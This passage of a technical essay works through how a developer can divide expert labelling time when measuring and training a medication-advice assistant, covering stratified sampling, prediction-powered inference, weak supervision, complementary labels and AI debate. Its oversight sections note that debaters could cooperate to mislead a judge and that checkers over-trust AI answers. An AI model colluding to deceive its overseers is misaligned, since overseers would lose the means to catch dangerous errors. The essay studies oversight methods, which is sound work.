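where the sum runs over the slices. One more label in a slice reduces this by about (W·L·σ)²/n². Dividing by c, the cost of a label in that slice, gives the reduction per dollar. If that figure were higher in one slice than in another, the developer could improve the estimate by moving money between them. At the best division it must be equal everywhere, which means that

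n is proportional to W·L·σ/√c.

Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, is a method for dividing samples among groups. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes its simplest form, in which groups with more variable outcomes get more samples. Adding harm weights and costs refines the same calculation.

If all errors count equally and all labels cost the same, W·L·σ is 0.0985 for the ordinary slice and 0.004 for the hard one. The hard slice then gets 0.004/0.1025, or 3.9% of the labels, compared with 1% under random sampling. Giving the hard slice a harm weight of 100 raises its W·L·σ to 0.4 and its share of the labels to 80%. If a hard label also costs four times as much as an ordinary one, the hard slice gets 67% of the labels and 89% of the money. A budget that would pay for 2,000 ordinary labels then buys about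 445 hard ones and 219 ordinary ones.

The harm weight also determines how much the developer gains from dividing the labels well. With 2,000 random labels, the estimate of 210 points has a standard error, or typical error due to chance, of about 100 points. Neyman allocation reduces the standard error to 11 points, which would take about 160,000 labels with random sampling. If errors count equally, the developer estimates the overall failure rate, which is 1.19%. Neyman allocation then reduces the standard error only from 0.24 to 0.23 percentage points, which random sampling could match with about 240 more labels.

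If every slice has its own limit, the calculation changes because the developer needs a usable estimate for each one. Measuring the hard slice's failure rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 0.4²/0.02² = 400 labels, however rare the slice is. With the remaining 1,600 labels, the developer could estimate the ordinary failure rate to within about a quarter of a point. But to get the same precision for each of 100 kinds of hard question, the pharmacist would have to label 40,000 questions.

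*An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) uses a number p to set the balance between overall precision and precision in the worst group. It combines the variances of the groups' separate estimates into a p-norm, which is their sum when p is 1. As p rises, the largest variance counts for more, and at infinity only the largest counts. The best division gives each group labels in proportion to σ^(2p/(p + 1)), where σ is the group's standard deviation. The hard slice then gets 80% of the labels when p is 1 and 94% at infinity. It gets this many even without a harm weight because the p-norm doesn't weight groups by size.

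### Training on the labels

The calculation changes if the developer uses the labels to improve the assistant. Suppose that training on n labels from a slice brings its error down to

a·n^(−b),

where a measures how hard the slice is to learn and b how quickly labels help. When b is ½, halving the error takes four times as many labels. One more label reduces total harm by W·L·a·b·n^(−b−1). Setting this reduction per dollar equal across slices, and assuming that b is the same in all of them, gives the training rule:

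n is proportional to (W·L·a/c)^(1/(1 + b)).

Rolf and colleagues derive the version without harm weights or costs. They also show that when all groups are equally hard to learn, the smallest groups should get more than their share of the training data, even if the only aim is a low average error. The first few labels in a small group reduce its error so quickly that they lower the average more than further labels in a large group would. With b = ½, a group with a 1% share would get about 4.5% of the labels.

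Suppose the assistant would make 20 times as many errors on hard questions as on ordinary ones after training on equal numbers of each, so that a is 20 times larger for the hard slice. The two rules then give the hard slice these shares of the labels:

| | Measuring | Training (b = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| All errors count equally | 3.9% | 26% |
| A hard error counts 100 times | 80% | 88% |
| A hard error counts 100 times and a hard label costs four times as much | 67% | 75% |

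The shares differ because measurement labels reduce the variance of a total, while training labels reduce the errors themselves. The measurement shares therefore depend on the spread. A slice that is half as common gets about half as many measurement labels, but more than half as many training labels because the power 1/(1 + b) is below 1.

The difference between measurement and training is clearest for a kind of question the assistant always gets wrong. Its results have zero spread, so once a few labels have made the problem clear, more add almost nothing to the measurement. For training, though, such questions may be the best use of labels. When the right answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, more training labels may not help, but the developer still needs to know how often the assistant fails.

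The training rule assumes that labels from one slice teach the assistant nothing about the others. But labels on ordinary questions may teach it something about hard ones, so Rolf and colleagues add an error term that falls with the total amount of data from all groups. They also add a constant for the error that no amount of data removes. If the shared term accounts for most of the improvement, the division hardly matters. In their fits, it made almost no difference for one set of photographs but mattered a lot for book reviews.

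Adding data from one slice can also worsen a model's performance on another. One of the five datasets consists of images of skin lesions from several studies. The largest study contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. When Rolf and colleagues left that study out, the model's AUROC for recognising malignant lesions in the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. A developer who adds thousands of easy medication questions could run into the same problem. The developer would need experiments to find out whether easy cases help or hurt performance on hard ones, because the formula assumes an answer.

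The values of a and b are also hard to estimate. Fitted values of b for the group's own data ranged from about 0.5 for the photographs to about 0.02 for reviews of fantasy books, with the skin images at 0.13 and 0.20. When b is 0.2, halving this part of the error takes 32 times as many labels. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) fitted the same type of curve to other models and found that small changes in the data could change the estimates greatly. Some of its subgroups didn't improve at all when they made up more of the training data.

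Rolf and colleagues tested how well such a fit can guide a second round of data collection. They fitted the curves to 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, then calculated the mix that should minimise the error of the worse-off genre. On average, this mix gave that genre a lower error than an equal split or one that matched the population, without raising the overall error. But when they repeated the process ten times with a new starting sample each time, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 4% when the next round had 5,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82% when it had 40,000.

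A small b probably explains part of this instability. To equalize the errors in two slices, the developer has to divide labels in proportion to a^(1/b). With b = ½, a slice whose a is 20 times larger would need 400 times as many labels. With b = 0.1, a 10% error in estimating a changes the recommended ratio by a factor of about 2.6. The rule for total harm is much less sensitive, because its exponent never exceeds 1. With only 2,000 labels, a developer would do better to use that rule's result as a rough guide than to fit separate curves for many kinds of question.

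### When the spreads are unknown

Neyman allocation requires knowing the spread within each group, which the developer can learn only by collecting labels, so the usual solution is a pilot round. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), people first check 10 outputs from each group. The method then divides the remaining labels roughly in proportion to the number of unchecked outputs in each group times the group's estimated spread.

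Ten labels can give a very misleading estimate of a group's spread. The assistant fails on 1% of ordinary questions, so ten labels on them have a 90% chance of including no failures. The estimated spread is then zero, and if the pilot found a failure in the hard slice, the formula would send every remaining label there. To prevent this, the paper adds half a failure and half a success to each group's results. A group with no failures in ten labels then has an estimated failure rate of 4.5% and a spread of 0.21, and a group with two failures has a rate of 22.7% and a spread of 0.42. With a harm weight of 100, the hard slice would get 67% of the remaining labels instead of the ideal 80%, which raises the variance by only about 8%.

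Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that relying on a small pilot can be worse than an even split, especially if the spreads are similar or outcomes are occasionally extreme. They study experiments that compare a treatment with a control, but the algebra is the same for two slices. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, works out the cost of a wrong split. If π is the share of labels one slice gets and π* is its ideal share, the variance exceeds the minimum by a fraction

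(π − π*)² / (π(1 − π)).

The denominator is small when π is close to 0 or 1, so the largest losses come from giving one slice almost no labels. An even split at worst doubles the variance compared with the best split, whatever the spreads are. In simulations based on four field experiments, Neyman allocation based on pilots of 30 people was often much less precise than the standard design. Its average loss was infinite in six of nine set-ups, because in some pilots one group appeared to need no further observations.

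Yamin instead calculates a range of plausible spreads for each group and applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. After a small pilot the ranges are wide and similar, so the split stays close to even, and it moves towards the ideal as evidence accumulates. Yamin suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations out of a total of n, which would be about 160 of the pharmacist's 2,000 labels. These labels can also count towards the final estimate. A pilot for many slices takes a much larger share of the budget. Ten labels for each of 100 kinds of hard question would use half of it.

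The developer can also adjust the split while the pharmacist works. After each batch, it assigns the next labels to the slice with the largest estimated value of (W·L·σ)²/(c·n²). If the harm weight is 100 and each slice has 100 labels, another hard label reduces the variance about 16 times as much as another ordinary one, so the hard slice keeps getting labels until it has about four times as many as the ordinary slice.

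An adaptive method can make the same mistake as a small pilot if it stops labeling a group after a few lucky results. The method of Aznag and colleagues guards against this by using the highest plausible spread for each group instead of the best estimate. A group with few labels has a wide range of plausible spreads, so it keeps getting labels until the range narrows. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead draws a random plausible spread for each group before every choice. It also recommends setting a minimum number of labels per group and deciding in advance which groups to report on.

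### Combining adaptive allocation with AI predictions

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) combines adaptive allocation with *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which uses cheap AI labels without assuming they are correct. An AI model labels every case, and people label a small sample to measure the model's error. Suppose an AI judge marks 14% of all hard medication answers as failures. The pharmacist labels a sample of the same answers and finds a failure rate 6 percentage points higher than the judge's rate on that sample. The corrected estimate for all hard medication answers is then 20%. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces this method to survey statistics, where it has long been known as the difference estimator.

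In a later version, PPI++, the developer multiplies the AI's labels by a number λ to reflect how informative they are:

estimate = λ × (average AI label over all cases) + average of (human label − λ × AI label) over the cases people labelled.

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the AI. AI labels are cheap enough to collect in large numbers, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the second average. Human labels should therefore be divided according to the spread of the remaining difference, not the spread of the human labels themselves. If the AI judge spots failures well on ordinary questions but poorly on hard ones, the hard slice should get more labels than before. For example, with a harm weight of 100, the hard slice's share rises from 80% to 87% if the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the pharmacist's is 0.8 on ordinary questions and 0.2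 on hard ones.

Ye and colleagues estimate the average human answer to each of a set of separate tasks, such as the questions in a survey. Their method starts with three human labels per task. It then repeatedly picks the task where another label is expected to reduce error most per dollar, with a bonus for tasks whose spread is still uncertain, and recalculates λ and the spread after each label.

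Their formula puts the importance weight w under the square root, so that n is proportional to √(w·A/c), where A is the variance of the remaining difference. The weight goes there because w multiplies the squared error of a separate estimate, whereas W·L multiplies a failure rate inside a single total and is squared when the total's error is squared. To use the formula for total harm, the developer has to set w to (W·L)². When errors count equally, entering W·L by mistake would give the hard slice 29% of the labels instead of 3.9%.

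The team tested the method on 100 simulated survey questions and on a real survey with 68 multiple-choice questions, each answered by between 651 and 2,058 people. For the real survey, GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers from a profile of them. The baseline gave every question the same number of labels and used the same AI correction. The adaptive method reached the same error as the baseline with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in the simulation, but at most 4.5% fewer on the real survey.

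With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the equal split had a lower error than the method on the real survey. This was mainly because of yes-or-no questions. When the first few answers to one were nearly all the same, the method underestimated the spread and stopped sampling that question before more answers could correct the estimate. The same could happen to a hard slice if its first few cases pass. The survey also measured people's own answers, which have no right or wrong, so it provides only indirect evidence about expert labels.

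The saving was small partly because an equal split was already close to the ideal division based on the true spreads. On the real survey with 2,000 labels, its error was only about 10% higher. The variances of the easiest and hardest questions differed by a factor of ten, but the ideal number of labels depends on the spread, which is the square root of the variance and differed by a factor of about three. For pass-or-fail answers, the spread rises only from 0.1 to 0.5 as the failure rate goes from 1% to 50%.

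Gains were also modest or inconsistent in other tests where the aim was an accurate average. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted AI answers into ten groups by an automatic score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. Using the scores again to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Unequal sampling sometimes helped more, but it made the estimate less accurate when the automatic scores were confident and people's verdicts still varied. If the groups were based on the medication assistant's confidence, unequal sampling would give few labels to the group containing its confident errors about lithium.

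*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) likewise finds that Neyman allocation gives the largest improvements on some tasks but does worse than the baseline on others. Proportional sampling is safer but gives smaller improvements. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) finds in simulations that dividing the labels unequally helps when the AI's predictions are noisier in one group than in another.

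Gains can be much larger when cases differ in importance. Ye and colleagues made up importance weights and label costs for the real survey. The adaptive method's error was up to 18% lower than an equal split's when one of these varied, and up to 40% lower when importance, cost and difficulty varied together. The team acknowledges that the weights were invented; nobody had measured how much each question mattered. The medication example is more extreme, since nearly all of its gain comes from the harm weight of 100.

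### Wrong weights and wrong boundaries

A developer can't check a harm weight by buying more labels. The table shows the effect of planning with the wrong weight. Each number is the variance of the estimated total harm, as a multiple of the smallest variance achievable with 2,000 labels.

| Share of labels on the hard slice | True weight 1 | True weight 10 | True weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (proportional to size) | 1.1 | 8.9 | 64 |
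| 3.9% (best for weight 1) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 16.5 |
| 29% (best for weight 10) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 80% (best for weight 100) | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Small errors in the weight matter little. Yamin's formula implies that a weight double or half the correct value raises the variance by at most 12.5%, though a tenfold error can triple it. A developer who can't decide between weights of 1 and 100 could split the labels evenly, which gives at most twice the variance of the correct weight.

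The weight also affects the total harm. The same failure rates add up to 210 points per thousand questions with a weight of 100, but only 30 with a weight of 10. The developer should therefore report the failure rate of each slice as well as the total, so that someone who disagrees with the weight can recalculate the total with a different one.

Wrong slice boundaries can do more damage than wrong weights. Suppose the developer uses the flagger with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, but treats its two groups as the true slices and so puts 80% of the labels on flagged questions. The 2,000 hard questions that the flagger missed are among 942,500 unflagged ones, which get only about 400 labels in total. An error on a hard question counts 100 times as much as one on an ordinary question, so the missed questions account for most of the uncertainty. The standard error of the total is about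 100 points per thousand questions, no better than with random sampling.

Neyman's formula can account for the flagger's mistakes if the developer estimates the actual spread of harm in each group. It then assigns only 33% of the labels to flagged questions and 67% to unflagged ones, and the standard error falls to about 65 points. Even so, the unflagged labels would include less than one dangerous error on average, so most samples would miss the harm among unflagged questions and a few would greatly overestimate it. Improving the flagger would help more than adjusting the split further. With 95% recall and the same false-alarm rate, the best split has a standard error of about 45 points, compared with 11 for a perfect flagger.

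A slice can also hide failures by being too broad. Suppose the assistant fails on 20% of hard questions, which come in 100 kinds. It might fail on 20% of each kind, or on every question of 20 kinds and none of the other 80. The spread is 0.4 either way, so Neyman allocation gives the slice the same number of labels, and the estimated total harm is the same. But in the second case, people who ask about one of those 20 kinds always get a wrong answer. The developer can detect the difference only by having the pharmacist record the kind of each question and by reserving some of the slice's labels for kinds with few or no labels.

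## Judging hard cases with less expert time

So far, the pharmacist has spent 20 minutes on each label. If each label took four minutes, the same 667 hours would cover 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. A developer can try to save expert time by letting an AI model judge most cases, asking specialists only about the part of a question they know, or having two AI models argue until a person has only one step left to check.

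Quicker judgements tend to be less accurate, and the two-point argument for noisy labels can be used to work out when the time saved makes up for the lost accuracy. The evidence in one label on a hard question, κ, is 1.31 if the expert is right 86% of the time, 0.55 at 75% and 0.08 at 60%. Matching one label at 86% accuracy takes about 2.4 labels at 75%, or 16 at 60%. If experts spend a fifth of the time on each label, they can give five labels in the time of one, which is worthwhile if accuracy falls from 86% to 75% but not if it falls to 60%. These figures refer to accuracy on the hard slice, whereas most experiments report an average over all their questions.

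### Mixing cheap and expert labels

In 2024, Mallen and Belrose tested how to split a budget between cheap and expert labels, using yes-or-no versions of standard language tests such as reading comprehension questions. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the cheap labels, and correct labels from the datasets stood in for an expert's. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. They priced an expert label at $1 and a cheap label at $0.10 in an invented currency, because labels for the work they had in mind would cost far more. A budget of $1,000 would therefore buy at most 1,000 expert labels.

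| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that are cheap | Share of money spent on cheap labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

On a small budget, the larger model learns more from ten cheap labels than from one correct label. On a medium budget, the developer can buy cheap labels until they stop helping and spend the rest on expert labels. On a large budget, the developer can buy enough expert labels to train the model fully, so cheap ones add nothing. The cheap labels cost more than the table shows, because the small model had first learned each task from 8,000 correctly labelled examples. At $1 each, those labels would cost about twice the largest budget in the table.

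The budgets at which the best mix changes also depend on the model. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, 256 correct examples were enough to draw out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but were not reliably enough for the 8B version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% after ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's training service. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a developer today would probably need fewer expert labels before cheap ones stopped helping. But a few examples can only draw out knowledge the model already has, and it may have none about the hard cases.

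Mallen and Belrose measured average accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of both answers, so their results don't show what happens to a rare kind of case. For the medication assistant as a whole, 2,000 expert labels would be a large budget, and cheap labels would add little. But in a random sample, only about 20 of those labels would fall in the hard slice. If the hard slice were a separate task, that budget would be tiny, and according to the table, it would be best to spend all of it on cheap labels. That works only if cheap labels are right more often than wrong, which may not be true of hard questions.

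Suppose an AI judge judges 98% of the million medication answers correctly and gets 20,000 wrong. Those errors could include all 10,000 hard questions. The other 10,000 errors would be spread over 990,000 ordinary questions, on which the judge would be right 99% of the time. A second judge that is wrong on 2% of every kind of question would also be 98% accurate, but it would mislabel only 200 hard questions. With a harm weight of 100 for hard questions, the first judge's errors count about 25 times as much as the second's.

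If the pharmacist checks 2,000 random verdicts, either judge will be wrong on about 40 of them. To tell the judges apart, the developer has to look at which questions the errors fall on. About half of the errors will be on hard questions if the judge gets all the hard questions wrong, and probably none or one if its errors are evenly spread.

The two judges would also have different effects on a model trained on their labels. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study a student model that learns from weaker supervisors. The student learns the errors that fit patterns it can represent and filters out the rest. Errors scattered at random over the medication questions would mostly cancel out. But "Keep taking lithium when ill" is a simple rule, and a student could learn it perfectly from labels that are 98% accurate.

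For a student that fits linear patterns by minimising squared error, Li and Cai show that

student's error = A + T,

where A is the error the student would have after training on correct labels, and T is the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. T can be anything from zero to the supervisor's whole error. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on which part of the supervisors' error the student can represent.

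Collecting more unlabelled questions doesn't reveal T, as Li and Cai show by constructing two worlds. Each supervisor answers every question the same way in both worlds, and the trained students look the same, but a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other. Comparing supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not which errors they share, and language models share many.

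A developer can use expert labels to choose an AI judge at a reasonable cost. Choosing among five judges requires estimating at most four unknown quantities, however complex the student is. The theory covers linear students and averages over all inputs, so it applies only loosely to a language model. To choose the best judge for hard questions, a developer would still need expert labels on hard questions.

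The developer could send each question to either the AI judge or the pharmacist instead of buying a fixed mix. Mallen and Belrose tried something similar, training the larger model on cheap labels and then buying expert labels for the examples it was least sure about. At a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. It made no difference at the other budgets in the table. The method would probably help even less on the hard slice, because it leaves the model's confident errors to the AI judge.

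A flagger that doesn't depend on the model's confidence would choose better questions, but the pharmacist still can't correct every wrong label by hand. Suppose a judge that gets every hard question wrong has labelled the pool, and the pharmacist replaces 2,000 of its labels. If those questions are chosen at random, about 20 hard questions get the right label and 9,980 stay wrong. With the 80% flagger from the earlier example, 278 get the right label and 9,722 stay wrong. Prediction-powered inference would correct the average calculated from the judge's labels, but not the individual labels.

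The developer can improve the ratio of right to wrong labels on hard questions by discarding the judge's labels on all 57,500 flagged questions and keeping only the pharmacist's labels there. That still leaves 2,000 wrong labels on the hard questions the flagger missed, about seven for each right one. It also discards up to 49,500 labels on ordinary questions, most of them correct. But these are only 5% of the labels on ordinary questions, and the model would learn little from more of the same kind.

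### Asking specialists what they can rule out

Some questions take a long time because no single expert knows every part of the answer. A question about lithium and failing kidneys, for example, involves both psychiatry and kidney medicine. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a method for multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is the right answer. A "yes" gives a full label, while a "no" gives a *complementary label*, which rules out only that option.

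Complementary labels are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Let A be its accuracy. When the system is right, its answer is never the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). The share of complementary labels that the system's answers avoid is therefore

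q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1),

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, for example, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 85%.

The formula multiplies any sampling error in q by K − 1, so the estimate is less precise than one from the same number of full labels. Its variance with n complementary labels is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for full labels. Matching the precision of one full label therefore takes

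1 + (K − 2)/A

complementary labels.

| Options | System right 80% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 17 | 41 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 29 | 71 |

Matching one full label takes more complementary labels as accuracy falls, so complementary labels are least efficient on the questions where a system does worst. If the medication assistant is right on 80% of hard questions and each has four options, a specialist has to rule one out in less than six minutes to save time over a 20-minute full label. The specialists' "yes" answers are also useful, since a random specialist says yes to a quarter of four-option questions. Combining both types of label reduces the number needed to about 2.2 questions per full label, which allows about nine minutes for each question.

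Yin and colleagues tested the estimator with simulated specialists, whose answers they derived from the known correct ones. With 300 complementary labels, the estimated accuracy of GPT-5 nano on questions from the US medical licensing exam averaged 92.7%, the same as its score on the full dataset. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 300 full labels. The estimates were much less precise when the task was sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, which the model did correctly only about a fifth of the time. Even with 15 complementary labels for every full label, the standard deviation was 16.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the full labels. Combining the two estimates, weighted by their precision, lowered the standard deviation to 6.5.

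The team also used complementary labels to guide an automated search for better ways of combining several model calls. The systems it found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. This comparison slightly favours the search, because the team tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better.

Real specialists would make mistakes, especially on hard questions. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time on four-option questions, and specialists wrongly reject the correct option one time in ten. The formula would then put the assistant's accuracy at about 73%. Choosing the specialist at random matters even more. If specialists could rule out whichever option they found easiest, they would tend to pick absurd ones. If the assistant never chose those options, the formula would put its accuracy at 100%.

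The options in a medication question also don't divide by specialty. For a lithium question, they might be to continue, reduce the dose, pause or go to hospital. A kidney specialist may be sure that continuing is dangerous but unable to judge the risk of a psychiatric relapse after a pause. An expert would have to rewrite each question so that each option fell within a single specialty. The method seems better suited to diagnosis, where a heart specialist can often say that a patient's illness is not a heart problem.

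### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers to a question and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Each model has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's argument, so the person may be able to judge a question that would be too complex for them to answer alone.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. It defines *debate query complexity* as the fewest bits a judge must inspect, across the question and transcript, to reach the right verdict every time.

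Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose the answer to a dosing question follows from a long calculation. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts the calculation or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can point to it. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has s steps and each combines two earlier results, the judge needs to read at most

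log₂(s) + 3

bits. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the step Bob chose, and the other three are its result and two inputs. For a million steps, the total is 23.

The debaters can use the same technique to check the judge's reasoning in a longer debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n, where n is the length of the input. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with n, given a fixed hint for each input length.

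The judge can't do much better than this. With ℓ yes-or-no readings, a judge can reach at most 2^ℓ different places in the text. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least log₂(n) readings. For a million bits, that is about 20, which the paper gives as the number of readings any debate needs in practice. But 20 is the minimum, and the constant factor can raise it. For example, cross-examination takes 43 readings if the calculation has n² steps.

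Each reading in this theory is a single bit, while an expert label may take 20 minutes. Most of the bits only identify the disputed step, so the pharmacist would make one judgement per debate, such as whether dehydration raises blood lithium levels, which could take a few minutes. However, the theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the flaw. If the pharmacist is wrong about one disputed step in ten, about one debate in ten can end with the wrong verdict. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values as open problems.

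*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies debates between Alice and Bob in which Bob can't tell which step of Alice's argument is wrong. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. Bob picks one at random, Alice splits that one, and after d rounds a person judges the small claim that remains.

The chance of catching a lie depends on how many of the smaller claims must be false if the main claim is false. Suppose Alice argues that a drug is effective because 66 of the 99 published trials support it, and that a majority of 50 would be enough. If the drug isn't effective, at least 17 of her 66 claims about trials must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim by checking one at random. If she cites only 50 trials, a single false claim could overturn her argument, and Bob may have to check all 50 to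 find it.

Li and colleagues measure this with the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is 4 when Alice cites two thirds of the trials. If Bob samples the claims in the best proportions, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ in each round and 1/ρ^d over d rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions raise it to 95%. Judging every small claim would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million. They also prove that no method can do much better if the only way to learn a person's verdict is to ask for it. In this example, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 verdicts.

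That is far too many verdicts for one medication question. An AI model that predicts the pharmacist's verdicts could replace most of them, but only if it predicts well on hard questions.

Safety claims often have the structure that takes the most expert time to judge. Suppose a patient takes ten medicines and Alice claims that no two of them interact dangerously. There are 45 pairs, and one dangerous pair makes the claim false, so ρ is 45. If Bob doesn't know which pair to suspect, he has a 1 in 45 chance of picking it, and no protocol can do much better than checking every pair. The protocol lets the developer set a limit on ρ, and Alice loses at once if her argument exceeds it. With a limit of 4, she would lose for listing the 45 pairs even if all of them were safe. Debate therefore takes little expert time on this type of question only if Bob already knows which pair is dangerous, and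 he may not know if both models have learned the same falsehood.

The debaters described so far knew what would convince the judge, but in training they have to learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model this as a series of questions in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each round, the debaters propose an answer, argue about it and receive a verdict on their arguments, but they never see the correct answer. The paper's debate learning dimension, d, equals the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters with a fixed strategy can guarantee when every verdict is right.

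Wrong verdicts can cause more mistakes here than in ordinary learning. If k verdicts are wrong, on some problems every learner makes on the order of k × d mistakes, while a learner that receives labels directly can keep its mistakes to about k, plus terms that grow more slowly than k. Suppose the pharmacist referees 2,000 random debates and is wrong on all 20 (1%) that concern hard questions. If d is 10, the debaters could give on the order of 200 wrong answers (about 10%). This is a worst case and leaves out a constant factor. Lechner and colleagues also prove that a suitable learner can keep its expected mistakes to 16kd, but in this example that is 3,200, which exceeds the number of debates.

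The same paper questions whether the debaters should be opponents. It describes a problem in which opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Its model assumes the debaters are trying to find the truth, so it leaves out the risk that debaters who cooperate in training could also cooperate in misleading the judge.

### Debates with human judges

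In experiments, debate has helped human judges much less than the theory allows. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 decisions by people recruited online. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and each had one true and one false answer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, using at most 100 words per turn. The team arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

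Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, participants questioned a single model that argued for one answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The improvement from debate is encouraging because many participants gave up a false belief, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If the errors are independent, it takes about 28 such verdicts to match one from an expert who is right 86% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy.

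A developer could keep the verdicts of confident non-experts and send the remaining questions to an expert. Among participants who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall. Of the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75.0% were right. With a cutoff of 85, the developer would save expert time on about a quarter of the questions, but a quarter of the verdicts it kept would be wrong.

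Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would cost even less, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results. When no beliefs were planted in advance, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Their review of earlier work suggests one reason for the differences. Debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and in one experiment it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. On the hard slice, two models that both know less than the pharmacist would contribute little.

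People who check an AI system's answers may also trust it too much. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked each of 192 people four difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model for as long as they liked and knew that it was usually right. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. With its help, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better (75%) by accepting its original answers without checking.

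Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the other participants' 69%, but they were right more often on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the models were several generations old, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, it matters a lot for hard cases, because the purpose of oversight is to find the model's errors, and a small gain on those questions may not show up in overall accuracy.

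Checkers will be more tempted to defer when errors are rarer. If a medication assistant answers 99% of questions correctly, a checker who approves everything will be right 99% of the time but will never catch a dangerous answer. The pharmacist may be less inclined to defer than a non-expert, but neither experiment tested experts in their own field or measured how much of an expert's time debate would save.

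### Quicker judgements still need a flagger

Even a large saving in time has little effect if the pharmacist spends it on random questions. At four minutes each, the budget covers 10,000 questions, of which about 100 will be hard. That is fewer than the 278 hard questions the pharmacist reaches at 20 minutes each with the 80% flagger. Combining the flagger with the quicker judgement raises the number to about 1,390. The methods for saving expert time don't identify hard questions. They let the pharmacist judge more questions, but the share that are hard still depends on the developer's selection.

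Quicker judgements also make it easier to check what the flagger missed. The audit of 1,410 unflagged questions takes 470 of the 667 hours at 20 minutes per question. At four minutes per question it takes 94 hours, leaving enough time to judge about 8,600 flagged questions, including nearly 1,200 hard ones.

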